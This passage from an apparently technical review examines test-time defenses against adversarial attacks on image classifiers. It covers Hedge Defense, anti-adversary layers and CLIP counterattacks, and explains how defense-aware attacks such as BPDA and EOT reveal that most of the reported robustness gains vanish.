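Answering at random only divides the error between the two cases. A defender who outputs +1 with probability $q$ at the ambiguous input is right with probability $q$ if the input is clean and $1 - q$ if it is attacked. With more classes, the best achievable accuracy can be lower. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives an example with three equally likely classes, all of which the attacker can move to the same point. The best classifier assigns each class a probability of 1/3 there and is wrong two thirds of the time. If one class is slightly too far away for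 the attacker to move it to a point shared with the others, the unavoidable error drops to one third.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this argument into an exact limit for two equally common classes. They call two inputs from different classes adversarially indistinguishable if the attacker can move both to the same point. Any classifier can get at most one of them right under attack. For a finite set of inputs, the smallest achievable number of mistakes is the largest number of indistinguishable pairs that can be formed using each input at most once. If each class has 100 images and 30 such pairs can be formed, every classifier makes at least 30 mistakes on the 200 images under attack. For continuous distributions, the pairing is done with optimal transport, the theory of matching one distribution to another with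 the smallest total penalty.

The limit applies to every rule that maps a received input to a label, so adding a defensive perturbation before the network cannot lower it. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) likewise derives limits that hold for all classifiers and depend on the geometry of the classes.

Such pairs seem to be rare in the standard image datasets. Two images are indistinguishable under the $\ell_\infty$ norm only if they are at most two attack radii apart, which is about 0.062 for CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues found no test image closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.094, after they excluded three of the 73,257 images because of duplicates and noise. The underlying distributions could contain closer pairs,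 but Yang and colleagues argue that these must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. Bhagoji and colleagues also found that robust networks fell well short of the theoretical limit on CIFAR-10, and that the gap grew with the attack radius. Ambiguous pairs therefore account for little of the remaining error on these datasets.

An attacked image can also be ambiguous when no other image in the dataset is close to it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) showed attacked CIFAR-10 images to people and found that they, too, often failed to give the original label. For some of these images, the attack has changed what people see, so the original label no longer fits. A defense that keeps the new label counts as failing, even though a human observer would agree with it.

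## Testing the defense against an attacker who knows it

In Wu and colleagues' main experiments, Hedge Defense corrected more errors than it introduced, but the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who does know can look for images that remain misclassified after the defensive perturbation. In independent tests with such attackers, Hedge Defense gives practically no gain in robust accuracy.

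### The defended classifier is a different function

Let $f$ be the trained network, and let $M(x', \omega)$ be the image that Hedge Defense produces from a received image $x'$ and a random start $\omega$. Anyone who submits an image gets the answer of the combined classifier

$$H(x', \omega) = f(M(x', \omega)).$$

The robust accuracy of a defended system therefore depends on the answers of $H$. An attack on the static model $f$ searches for points where $f$ is wrong. $H$ may classify some of these points correctly, and it may misclassify other points that $f$ gets right. A transferred attack tests $H$ only at the points found by attacking $f$, so it can easily make $H$ look more robust than it is.

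Wu and colleagues justify this way of testing with a rule that "defenses should never interfere with the attacking stage." Their reason is that breaking the rule can make a defense look stronger than it is. In one variant, they added a single defensive step to the image after each step of the attack, and robust accuracy rose above 80%. That figure reflects a bad attack, probably because the defensive steps kept undoing the attack's progress.

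But the rule also excludes any attack that takes the defense into account, and researchers in this field usually assume that the attacker knows the defense. Croce and colleagues give the attacker the network's parameters, any auxiliary networks and the details of the test-time optimization. The attacker lacks only the state of the random number generator, so they cannot predict the next random start. To satisfy both concerns, evaluators can run attacks on both $f$ and $H$ and count an image as lost if either succeeds, so that a poor attack on $H$ cannot make the defense look better.

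Some later papers also begin with an attacker who does not know the defense. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* assumes in its main experiments that the attacker is unaware of the defender's perturbation, then describes an attack tailored to it. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) claims robustness only against transferred attacks and calls the fully defense-aware attacker an open challenge. Such a restricted claim can be correct, but users can rely on it only while the defense stays secret.

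### BPDA: a simpler step in the backward pass

Gradient attacks work by computing how the loss changes with the image, and some defenses contain steps that make this hard. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. A pixel at 0.34 becomes 0.3, and it still becomes 0.3 if the attacker raises it slightly. The slope of the rounding step is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the image.

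Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, gets around this. The attacker runs the real defense in the forward pass but replaces the difficult step with a smooth one when computing the gradient. The most common replacement is the identity function, which has a slope of 1. In the rounding example, the attacker computes the network's gradient at 0.3 and applies it to the original value of 0.34. If the gradient points upwards, a few small steps take the pixel past 0.35, and the defense then rounds it to 0.4.

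For Hedge Defense, write the defended image as $x' + \delta(x', \omega)$, where $\delta$ is the defensive perturbation. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

$$\nabla_{x'} \left(-\log H_y\right) = \left(I + \frac{\partial \delta}{\partial x'}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla \left(-\log f_y\right)\big|_{x' + \delta},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_y$ is the probability $H$ gives the true class. BPDA drops the second term in the brackets. Wu and colleagues arrive at the same approximation by leaving the sign function and the projection out of their derivation. The second term then consists of second derivatives of the summed loss, which they found to be extremely small and expensive to compute.

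With the sign function left in, the term is zero at almost every point. Each defensive step uses only the signs of the gradient, and a tiny change to the image usually changes none of them, so $\delta$ stays constant. The identity therefore gives the exact slope, except where pixel values are clipped at black or white. But $\delta$ jumps when the attacker's change flips the sign for a pixel value, and an attacker who follows the slope finds these jumps only by chance. At a jump, the defender moves that pixel value the other way, which can shift it by up to 16/255 at the usual defensive radius.

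BPDA is not a sufficient test by itself, partly because, as Croce and colleagues warn, the identity can be a weak substitute for a procedure with many iterations. Yoon and colleagues' strongest test of their own purification defense used BPDA and left 69.71% robust accuracy. All the steps of that defense were differentiable, so Croce and colleagues computed the real gradient and lowered the figure to 33.7%. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) still lists the same defense at 70.01% under BPDA. Like any attack, BPDA gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and that bound can be very loose.

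### EOT: averaging over the random start

Randomness causes a separate problem. An image that fools the classifier with one random start may not fool it with the next, and the gradient changes from draw to draw as well. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) has the attacker raise the average loss over all the random draws. In practice, the attacker averages the gradient over $S$ of them:

$$\nabla_{x'} \, \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[-\log H_y(x', \omega)\right] \approx \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \nabla_{x'} \left(-\log H_y(x', \omega_s)\right)$$

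The random error of this average is proportional to $1/\sqrt{S}$, so four draws halve it and 100 draws reduce it to a tenth.

In the two-class softmax example from the previous section, a single draw may not give the attacker a useful gradient. In 15 draws out of 16, the ascent takes the clean input from 10 to 18, where the classifier is so confident that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In the remaining draw, the ascent ends at 2, where the classifier is wrong and the gradient is large. An attacker who averages four draws has a 23% chance of including at least one large gradient, and one who averages 100 draws has a 99.8% chance.

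Averaging takes a lot of computation because every draw requires a full run of the defense. If researchers lack the resources to attack a defense properly, it has not been shown to be robust. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), which combines BPDA and EOT to test a defense for audio, reports that the computation grows rapidly with the number of attack steps and draws. It leaves one competing defense out of the defense-aware comparison for this reason. *TARO* (2026), a defense for images, uses 50 attack steps with 15 draws each. In *DRIFT* (2025), combining BPDA and EOT reduces JPEG compression to 0% robust accuracy on all four networks tested, but the gradients for a diffusion-based defense needed more memory than was available.

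### Wu and colleagues' own attack on the defense

Wu and colleagues tested one attack on the complete system, in an appendix. At each step, the attack runs the whole defense on the current image from a new random start, computes the gradient of the true class's loss at the defended image, and uses the gradient's sign to update the undefended image. This is a form of BPDA that treats the defense as the identity function when computing gradients. They tried it on one network, which Carmon and colleagues had trained with additional unlabeled images.

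| Attack computed on | Accuracy of the static model | Accuracy with Hedge Defense |
|---|---|---|
| The static model | 63.17% | 66.38% |
| The defended model | 67.08% | 65.78% |

The attacker gained 0.6 points by knowing about the defense. Wu and colleagues compare the remaining 65.78% with the static model's 63.17% and conclude that the defense still adds 2.61 points. The attack also became 3.9 points less effective against the static model, which confirms that $f$ and $H$ have different weaknesses.

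There are good reasons to doubt that the defense-aware attack came close to the worst case. It used one random start per step, with no averaging. It raised the ordinary cross-entropy loss of the true class. The static model's 63.17% is likewise a PGD result, and other attacks lower that model's accuracy to 60.08% in the worst case. Most importantly, the defense-aware attack left the defended network with 65.78% accuracy, while Wu and colleagues' nine transferred attacks together left it with 63.10%, so an attacker who knew nothing about the defense would have done better by trying all nine.

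Wu and colleagues also argue that an attacker who knows the defense has a harder task, because they need a whole neighborhood of misclassified points, or a place where the true class is no longer the smoother one, rather than a single misclassified point. They suggest that the attacker could keep querying with Square after its first success, or have FAB keep some distance from the boundary. This describes the task fairly but doesn't show how often an attacker would fail, and PGD often ends well inside the misclassified region without being modified to do so.

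### Whether the defense hides its gradients

Many broken defenses had obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradients that are of little use to attacks even though adversarial examples are still nearby. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of the problem, and Wu and colleagues checked all five, using the TRADES network for the figures in the first row.

| Sign of obfuscated gradients | What Wu and colleagues found |
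|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks | FGSM leaves 68.21% accuracy, PGD 58.99% |
| Black-box attacks beat gradient attacks | Square and RayS leave more accuracy than PGD and C&W |
| Attacks without a radius limit sometimes fail | They always succeed |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples | Accuracy on random points stays about as high as with random noise alone |
| A larger attack radius does not help the attacker | It does help |

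None of the five signs appears, but the check has a serious gap. The 58.99% under PGD comes from a transferred attack, as do the Square, RayS and C&W results. These attacks were computed on the static model, which was not suspected of masking its gradients. Testing whether $H$ has useful gradients requires computing the attacks on $H$ itself.

Athalye and colleagues also distinguish three causes of obfuscation. Gradients may be undefined or useless because of a step like rounding, they may vary at random, or they may vanish or explode. Wu and colleagues address the first with the BPDA test above and say that the other two do not apply to Hedge Defense. But random variation seems to apply, since the procedure begins with random noise. They tested EOT against plain random noise and found that EOT made no difference, but they report no such test for Hedge Defense.

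### Croce and colleagues' test

Croce and colleagues attacked the defended model with a stronger combination of methods. They ran APGD with the targeted DLR loss for 50 steps toward each of five wrong classes. They used BPDA to approximate gradients through the defensive steps and averaged each gradient over four random starts.

To save computation, they computed the attack on a surrogate, a copy of Hedge Defense with 5 steps instead of 20, and then tested the resulting images on the full 20-step version. With five targets, 50 attack steps and four draws, the attack runs the defense 1,000 times per image. Each run of the 5-step copy takes about six forward and backward passes, or about 6,000 in total, while the full defense would need about 21,000. The shortcut is reasonable because Wu and colleagues found that the defense converges after a few steps.

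The test covered 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and three adversarially trained networks, at an attack radius of 8/255. All figures are robust accuracies in percent.

| Network | Static model | Defended, attack from static model | Defended, attack from 5-step copy | Defended, worst of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 63.0 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 61.0 |
| Carmon and colleagues (2019) | 59.2 | 65.5 | 59.6 | 59.2 |
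| Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) | 45.0 | 54.1 | 45.8 | 45.2 |

Against transferred attacks, the defense appears to add 2.9, 6.3 and 9.1 points on the three networks. When the attacker accounts for the defense, the differences are −2.0, 0.0 and +0.2 points, respectively. Inference still takes 46 times as long as for the static model.

Wu and colleagues' own defense-aware attack left the network by Carmon and colleagues with 65.78% accuracy, while Croce and colleagues' attack left it with 59.6%. Croce and colleagues' 1,000 images may be slightly harder than the full test set, but the static model's accuracy differs by only about a point between the two samples, so the better attack must account for most of the remaining gap. Croce and colleagues changed the loss, the step rule and the averaging all at once, so their results do not show which change mattered most.

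For the Gowal network, part of the apparent 6.2-point gain arose because the AutoAttack library returns the clean image by default when an attack fails. Returning the highest-loss image instead reduced the gain to 2.9 points, and attacking the defended model then removed another 4.9 points. Changing which image is returned requires no knowledge of the defense, so the default can inflate results even when a paper claims robustness only to transferred attacks.

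The same default misled other researchers. Croce and colleagues retested SODEF, which adds a layer defined by a differential equation to a TRADES network. Transferred AutoAttack images left it with 60.9% robust accuracy, well above the static model's 53.9%, but transferring the highest-loss images from APGD left only 52.2%. They add that AutoAttack also transfers poorly because it isn't designed to make a misclassification more confident once it has found one.

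### What 20 images in 1,000 can show

The drop from 63.0% to 61.0% amounts to 20 of the 1,000 images. Croce and colleagues report a spread of 0.14 points for the lower figure, presumably across repeated runs with different random starts. This spread does not measure how much the result would change with a different set of 1,000 images.

Since both versions classified the same images, what matters is how many images they disagree on. Let $b$ be the number that only the static model gets right under attack and $c$ the number that only the defended model gets right, so that $b - c = 20$. If the defense made no difference on average, chance alone would give this gap a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{b + c}$. Croce and colleagues do not report $b$ and $c$, but three made-up cases show the range:

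| Only static right | Only defended right | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4.5 images | 4.5 |
| 40 | 20 | 7.7 images | 2.6 |
| 100 | 80 | 13.4 images | 1.5 |

The defense almost certainly weakens the network in the first two cases, but the gap in the third could easily be due to chance. It is therefore plausible but not established that Hedge Defense harms this network, and the other two networks show no harm.

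The evidence against a sizable gain is stronger. Even in the third case, a 95% interval would run from a loss of about 46 images to a gain of about 6 (0.6 points). Under the transferred attack, the defense had appeared to gain 2.9 points.

Few researchers have attacked the defended versions, so their true robust accuracy may be some way below the reported figures. The static models have been attacked by many researchers, and the scores of those models barely change any more. Taking the worst of two attacks on a random classifier can understate its accuracy, because the attacker gets two chances at a favorable draw, but this lowered the scores by only 0.1 to 0.6 points.

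### A retest on the full test set

In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) retested Hedge Defense to compare it with their own defense. They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, three other networks and nine attacks. They computed three attacks on the defended model: AutoAttack, RayS, and APGD with 20 EOT draws. They transferred the other six from the static model, and the transferred APGD attacks always returned a perturbed image.

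| Network | Static, worst case | Hedge Defense, worst case | Hedge Defense, direct APGD with EOT | Hedge Defense, transferred targeted APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, OAAT training | 51.01 | 50.68 | 63.20 | 50.76 |
| ResNet-18, DAJAT training | 52.45 | 52.55 | 66.38 | 52.67 |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES with weight perturbation | 56.12 | 55.72 | 69.51 | 55.79 |

Hedge Defense changes worst-case accuracy on the three networks by −0.33, +0.10 and −0.40 points. It also lowers clean accuracy on all three, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. Across these networks and the three in Croce and colleagues' results, it never adds more than 0.2 points to worst-case accuracy.

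Wu and colleagues seem to have tested the third network too, since they report the same clean accuracy of 85.36%. They found that worst-case accuracy improved from 56.51% to 59.15%.

Kulkarni and Weng's direct APGD attack had access to the defense, yet it left the defended model with 12 to 14 points more accuracy than the transferred targeted attack did. This suggests that the gradients of $H$ are hard to use without the right settings, which Wu and colleagues' check for obfuscated gradients could not have shown. Kulkarni and Weng do not say whether they used BPDA on Hedge Defense. They also ran direct APGD with a different setup from the targeted attack, so the loss may explain part of the difference.

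The strength of the transferred attack is harder to explain. Wu and colleagues' transferred version of targeted APGD left the third network with 64.06% accuracy, and the defense still showed clear gains against Croce and colleagues' transferred attacks, even after they corrected the problem with failed attacks. Kulkarni and Weng ran three restarts. If they also tried the image from every restart and target class on the defended model, they had many chances to fool it on each input, which would make the attack much stronger. They don't specify whether they did this. If the result holds, an attacker can remove the gain without knowing that the defense exists.

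Kulkarni and Weng developed a rival method, so they had some reason to want Hedge Defense to score low. But their worst-case results agree with those of Croce and colleagues, who had no competing defense in the comparison. *Diversifying Counterattacks* also describes existing test-time defenses as vulnerable to attacks designed specifically against them, though it doesn't retest Hedge Defense against such an attack.

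### A test procedure

Croce and colleagues end with recommendations for testing this kind of defense. Combined with more recent practice, they give the following order of work:

1. Attack the static model and record its robust accuracy on the same images. A defended model's score means little without this baseline.
2. Transfer attacks from the static model and from other public networks, returning the highest-loss image even if the attack failed. If AutoAttack seems weaker than PGD here, it is probably returning clean images.
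3. Run black-box attacks such as Square and RayS on the full defense. If they leave less accuracy than gradient attacks do, the gradients are misleading.
4. Run APGD on the full defense with several losses and restarts, using exact gradients wherever memory allows. A one-step attack that beats a multi-step one is another sign of misleading gradients.
5. If exact gradients are missing or vanish, use BPDA and try more than one approximation. For a defense by Shi and colleagues, Croce and colleagues averaged the gradients over all the intermediate images, and robust accuracy fell to 3.7%.
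6. If the defense is random, average over draws and add more until the score stops falling. Fixing the random seed shows how much of the robustness comes from randomness alone.
7. Write an attack for this particular defense and tune it. If it does worse than a transferred attack, it needs more work.
8. Count an image as lost if any attack succeeds, and compare the result with the baseline.

The sixth step can require far more than four draws. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a classifier that adds noise to an image at several resolutions and combines the results. Their attack kept improving as they used more draws, up to about 100 per attack step. AutoAttack had left this defense with 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and their best attacks left it with about 11%, though on only 100 images. They also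 attacked images that the classifier had got wrong without an attack, because the classifier might have got them right on another random draw.

Zhang and colleagues also used a check that could come before the last step. An evaluator retrains only the final layer of the defended network so that every test image is known to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that fails to find some of these examples is too weak to test the defense reliably. The original evaluation of the defense passed this check for only 60% of the images.

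Attacks can have errors too. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation ran several attack stages in sequence and measured each stage's radius from the previous stage's result rather than from the original image, so the total change could be up to ten times too large. They now save the attacked images and score them against the original defense with a separate program, a sensible precaution for anyone who claims to have broken a defense.

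The seventh step is the easiest to do badly. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests a defense that includes a detector against an attack that tries to both fool the classifier and avoid the detector. When the attack puts no weight on avoiding the detector, the defense keeps 39.6% robust accuracy on ImageNet. A weight of 0.1 lowers this to 27.2%, but a weight of 1 leaves it at 34.7%, because the attack then favors avoiding the detector too heavily over fooling the classifier. Testing only one badly chosen weight would therefore have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

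*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) also pushes images towards confident predictions. The success of the attack designed against it similarly depends on particular settings, but the paper instead takes this as a sign that the defense is hard to exploit. An attacker can try many settings and keep the best, so the defense's lowest score is the relevant one. *ATAC* (2025) follows the stricter standard and gives its attackers every component of the defense, including the threshold that determines when to correct an image.

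Neither test of Hedge Defense fully follows this procedure. Croce and colleagues used only four draws and reported no black-box attack on it. Kulkarni and Weng used 20 draws and ran RayS, a black-box attack, but their direct attacks left the defense with much higher accuracy than their transferred attacks did. A more thorough attack would probably lower the defended scores further, since neither test gives evidence that they had reached their minimum.

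### Nine defenses and the idea behind them

Croce and colleagues examined nine test-time defenses, including Hedge Defense. Some of the others also change the image, while the rest adapt the network's parameters or internal activations. Croce and colleagues measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all nine, and less than half the reported figure for four of them.

Five of the defenses use a static model that is already robust. Four of these, including Hedge Defense, lowered the model's robust accuracy by 1.0 to 5.5 points, and the fifth left it unchanged. The other four defenses start from static models with a robust accuracy between 0% and 7.7%. They raised it to between 3.7% and 33.7%, well below what adversarial training alone achieves.

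Croce and colleagues call these results disappointing but write that they "do not challenge the whole idea" of adapting at test time. That seems logically right, because they broke each defense with an attack chosen for it, and nine such failures do not prove that every perturbation rule must fail. They still expect adaptive defenses could bring significant gains, and they ask researchers to weigh any gain against the added computation.

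They also suggest that the extra computation could be an advantage if it made even more work for the attacker. Hedge Defense does not achieve this in their test. The four draws and the 5-step copy made each attack step take about 24 times as much computation as on the static model, while the defender's inference time rose 46-fold.

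## Choosing another objective for the corrective perturbation

Hedge Defense raises the summed loss of all classes because the defender doesn't know which class is right. Other methods choose the perturbation using a different quantity, such as the confidence of the current prediction, the agreement between altered copies of the image, or the distance the image moves in the network's internal representation. None of these depends on the true label either, so each method works only to the extent that optimizing its objective moves the image towards the right class. An attacker who knows the objective can search for images that it moves towards a wrong class.

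### Reinforcing the current prediction

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-adversaries*, propose a layer that moves every input further from the decision boundary. The anti-adversary layer takes the class $\hat{y}$ that the network predicts for the received image $x'$ and lowers the loss of that class:

$$\gamma = \underset{\zeta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; -\log f_{\hat{y}}(x' + \zeta)$$

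The layer takes two steps along the sign of the gradient, each of size 0.15, or about 38/255. The algorithm doesn't limit the total change, so a pixel value can move by up to 76/255, almost ten times the usual attack radius. With AutoAttack run on the combined system, the layer raised accuracy from 60.53% to 79.21% for a CIFAR-10 network trained with adversarial weight perturbation. Across five robust networks, the average gain was about 19 points, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

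A layer that only reinforces the current answer should not be able to do this, because it leaves wrong predictions wrong. Hedge Defense does the same with a two-class softmax, but this layer does it with any number of classes. Alfarra and colleagues concede that any image that fools the static model also fools the defended one. They call an attacker who uses this fact the least realistic kind, and conclude that the static model's accuracy is a lower bound on the defended model's. But this fact makes it an upper bound. It is a lower bound because the layer is also designed to keep correct predictions correct. If both properties hold exactly, the layer does not change robust accuracy.

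The apparent gain arises because high confidence flattens the cross-entropy loss, which then cannot guide an attack. For example, Alfarra and colleagues report that NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from queries, reduced an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 to 4.8% accuracy after 10,000 queries, but only to 72.7% with the layer in place. The layer had not moved the decision boundary, so the images that fooled the network still existed, but NES no longer found them.

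The RayS attack uses only the predicted label, so confidence scores do not affect it. Croce and colleagues ran it with 10,000 queries and measured 66.6% robust accuracy both with and without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues' own label-only test had also found equal accuracy for both versions, but at 86.0%, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%, so the attack had probably not run for long enough. Adversarial images generated with APGD on the static model reduced the accuracy of both versions to 63.7%.

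Alfarra and colleagues also prove that SimBA, a simple query attack, needs more queries against the layer. The theorem assumes that the layer moves the input along the same direction as the attack. It concerns the number of queries needed to raise the loss, so it can hold even if the decision boundary does not change. The extra queries could matter for a service that returns probabilities and limits how many queries users can make, but an attacker can avoid them by ignoring the probabilities.

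### Restoring the structure of natural images

An attack on a classifier also disturbs properties of the image that the attacker did not aim at. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, use one such property to undo the attack. They train a small extra network on the classifier's features so that altered copies of one image (crops and color changes) get similar outputs, while copies of different images get dissimilar ones. The contrastive loss measures how badly this fails:

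$$L_s(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[ s_{ij} \log \frac{e^{\cos(v_i, v_j)/T}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(v_i, v_k)/T}} \right]$$

Here $v_i$ is the extra network's output for copy $i$, $s_{ij}$ is 1 if copies $i$ and $j$ both come from the received image and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is a constant. Attacks raise this loss. The defender lowers it with 40 gradient steps, keeping the corrective perturbation within twice the attack radius.

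On a CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, this reversal raised accuracy from 60.90% to 63.83% under a C&W attack and from 60.22% to 67.79% under AutoAttack. The gain is larger under AutoAttack because, as with Hedge Defense, the software returns clean images when it fails. Croce and colleagues got 67.0% with AutoAttack's images but 63.9% with an attack that always returned its worst point. When they attacked the whole defense, using BPDA and averaging over 16 random draws, accuracy fell to 58.4%, below the static model's 59.4%. With the random seed fixed, the defense's accuracy was 56.4%, so randomness accounted for about two points. They had to process images in batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have weakened the defense because it takes its comparison images from the same batch, but their results for transferred attacks closely match the original ones.

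Mao and colleagues had tested an attacker who knows the defense and reached the opposite conclusion. Their attacker maximizes

$$-\log f_y(x') - \lambda L_s(x'),$$

which rewards images that fool the classifier and still have a low contrastive loss. As $\lambda$ grew from 0 to 10, the defense's advantage shrank, but the attack on the classifier weakened even more. They concluded that the attacker does best by ignoring the defense. However, this attack never runs the defense. It looks for images that leave the defender little to correct, while Croce and colleagues looked for images that the network still misclassifies after the correction, however large the correction is. The second search has far more solutions.

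Mao and colleagues also offer a proof that the reversal raises the upper bound on accuracy without lowering the lower bound, but accuracy itself can still decrease within those bounds. The proof assumes that the reversal restores the contrastive structure of the clean image, but in their measurements the reversal brought the classifier's features only about 10% closer to those of the clean image on average.

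Shi and colleagues (2020) use a simpler objective, the distance between the network's outputs for two altered copies $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$:

$$L_{\text{aux}}(x) = \| f(a_1(x)) - f(a_2(x)) \|_2$$

The defender takes five steps at each of eleven defensive radii and keeps the result with the lowest objective value. However, two copies can agree on a wrong class as perfectly as on the right one. Shi and colleagues reported 51.02% robust accuracy against one-step FGSM images generated from the static model. In their tests, FGSM often lowered accuracy more than PGD, a standard sign of a faulty evaluation. When Croce and colleagues attacked all the intermediate images of the purification at once, robust accuracy fell to 3.7%.

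Hwang and colleagues (2021) instead trained a discriminator, a network that estimates whether an image has been attacked, and perturbed the image to lower that estimate. Their AID-purifier is a rare case where the defended model beat the static model in a direct test, with 29.1% accuracy against 10.5% on SVHN at a radius of 12/255. But the static model was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues note that ordinary adversarial training reaches more than 40% on the same task.

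The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Accuracies are in percent, inference time is relative to the static model, and the retests are by Croce and colleagues.

| Method | Objective | Reported | Retested | Static model | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary layer | Raise confidence in the current class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Contrastive reversal | Lower the contrastive loss | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
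| Self-supervised purification | Make altered copies agree | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| AID-purifier | Look unattacked to a discriminator | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Hedge Defense | Raise the summed loss | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |

The static models differ, so the objectives can't be ranked against each other by comparing rows. Each row does allow a fair comparison with its own static model. Only purification improves on its static model, by 3.7 points, and it starts from a network with no robustness.

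### Counterattacks for CLIP

Since 2025, much of the work on corrective perturbations has turned to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP converts images and texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that it can compare. To classify an image, the user writes a text such as "a photo of a dog" for every class, and CLIP predicts the class whose text embedding is closest in direction to the image embedding. This works without any training on those classes, but adversarial perturbations easily fool it. Over 16 datasets, ordinary CLIP's accuracy averages 61.5% on clean images, 2.7% under PGD at 1/255 and 0.1% at 4/255.

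Adversarial training on CLIP's scale takes a great deal of computation, and fine-tuning on a smaller dataset costs accuracy elsewhere. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* therefore leaves the network alone and counterattacks the image. The method, test-time counterattack or TTC, starts from an odd observation. Let $E$ be CLIP's image encoder and $n$ a small random noise. The relative drift of an image is

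$$\tau(x') = \frac{\|E(x' + n) - E(x')\|}{\|E(x')\|}.$$

For noise of 1/255 or 4/255, images attacked with PGD drift less than clean ones. The paper calls this false stability and interprets it as a sign that the attack has trapped the image in a bad region of the embedding space. The defender then does the following:

1. Add uniform noise of up to 4/255 to the received image and compute $\tau$.
2. If $\tau$ is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy version.
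3. Otherwise, take a few gradient steps that raise $\|E(x' + \delta) - E(x')\|$, keeping $\delta$ within 4/255.
4. Average the perturbations from all the steps, giving each one about 7.4 times the weight of the one before, and classify the result.

The objective doesn't require a label or a list of classes. It increases a distance that is zero at the received image, so the noise also provides a starting direction.

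The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the 16 datasets, which include CIFAR-10, ImageNet and datasets of pets, cars, food, textures, satellite images and tissue slides. The attacker knows CLIP's weights but not the defense.

| Defense | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Random noise of 4/255 | 61.6 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Anti-adversary layer | 57.4 | 12.0 | 0.5 |
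| Hedge Defense | 56.6 | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| Averaging over nine crops and flips | 61.8 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
| Counterattack | 59.8 | 39.2 | 20.6 |

Hedge Defense does poorly here, as expected for a model without adversarial training. The counterattack's results use two steps at an attack radius of 1/255 and five at 4/255. A defender who doesn't know the radius cannot choose between these settings, and the paper recommends at most three steps in that case. Five steps reduce average clean accuracy to 56.0%.

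The threshold also protects clean images less reliably than the averages suggest. On ImageNet, clean accuracy drops from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. A threshold of 0.05 keeps average clean accuracy at 61.6% but gives only 4.6% robust accuracy at 1/255, while a threshold of 0.4 gives 44.5% robust and 47.8% clean accuracy. Even images that the threshold exempts from correction receive random noise, which alone lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.1% to 81.2%.

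One dataset, PCAM, inflates the robust averages. Its task is to decide whether a tissue slide contains a tumor, so guessing gives about 50%, and CLIP's clean accuracy is only 52%. The counterattack raises accuracy under attack from nearly zero to 47.4% at 4/255, which is no better than guessing. PCAM contributes about 3 of the 20.6 points in the average.

The counterattack also works on adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models, but less well. It adds 2.5 points to TeCoA and 2.1 points to PMG-AFT at 1/255. It adds 13.9 points to FARE, whose gentler fine-tuning leaves the encoder more sensitive.

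### Why attacked CLIP images look stable

Hedge Defense assumes that an attack leaves an image unstable, while the CLIP counterattack detects attacks by the image's unusual stability. The CLIP paper presents its finding as contradicting Wu and colleagues, but the two papers measured different quantities on different networks.

Wu and colleagues compared two classes at the same attacked image and claimed that the loss of the wrong class is steeper. The CLIP paper compared a clean image with an attacked one, using an embedding that does not separate the classes. Both findings can be true, because an embedding can move little under noise while the wrong class's loss is the steeper of the two.

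The type of perturbation also matters. On Wu and colleagues' TRADES network, random noise did not change most of the wrong predictions caused by PGD, but a second gradient attack did. The counterattack in CLIP uses both noise, to identify attacked images, and gradient steps, to move them.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, show that the strength of the noise can reverse the pattern. On ordinary CLIP, attacked images drift slightly less than clean ones under weak noise but much more under strong noise. They found the same reversal with Gaussian noise, and the larger drift also appeared under strong color changes and geometric distortions. Their explanation is that the attack pushes the image into a small, isolated region, and only strong noise carries it out, often back to where clean images lie. In support of this, adding uniform noise of 48/255 to every image raised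 accuracy under a 4/255 attack from 0.01% to 60.5%.

In two adversarially trained CLIP models, they found no meaningful difference in drift between clean and attacked images. The counterattack relies on that difference, while Hedge Defense requires an adversarially trained model, so training explains part of the disagreement. The finding does not confirm Wu and colleagues' claim, though, because embedding drift cannot show which of two classes has the steeper loss.

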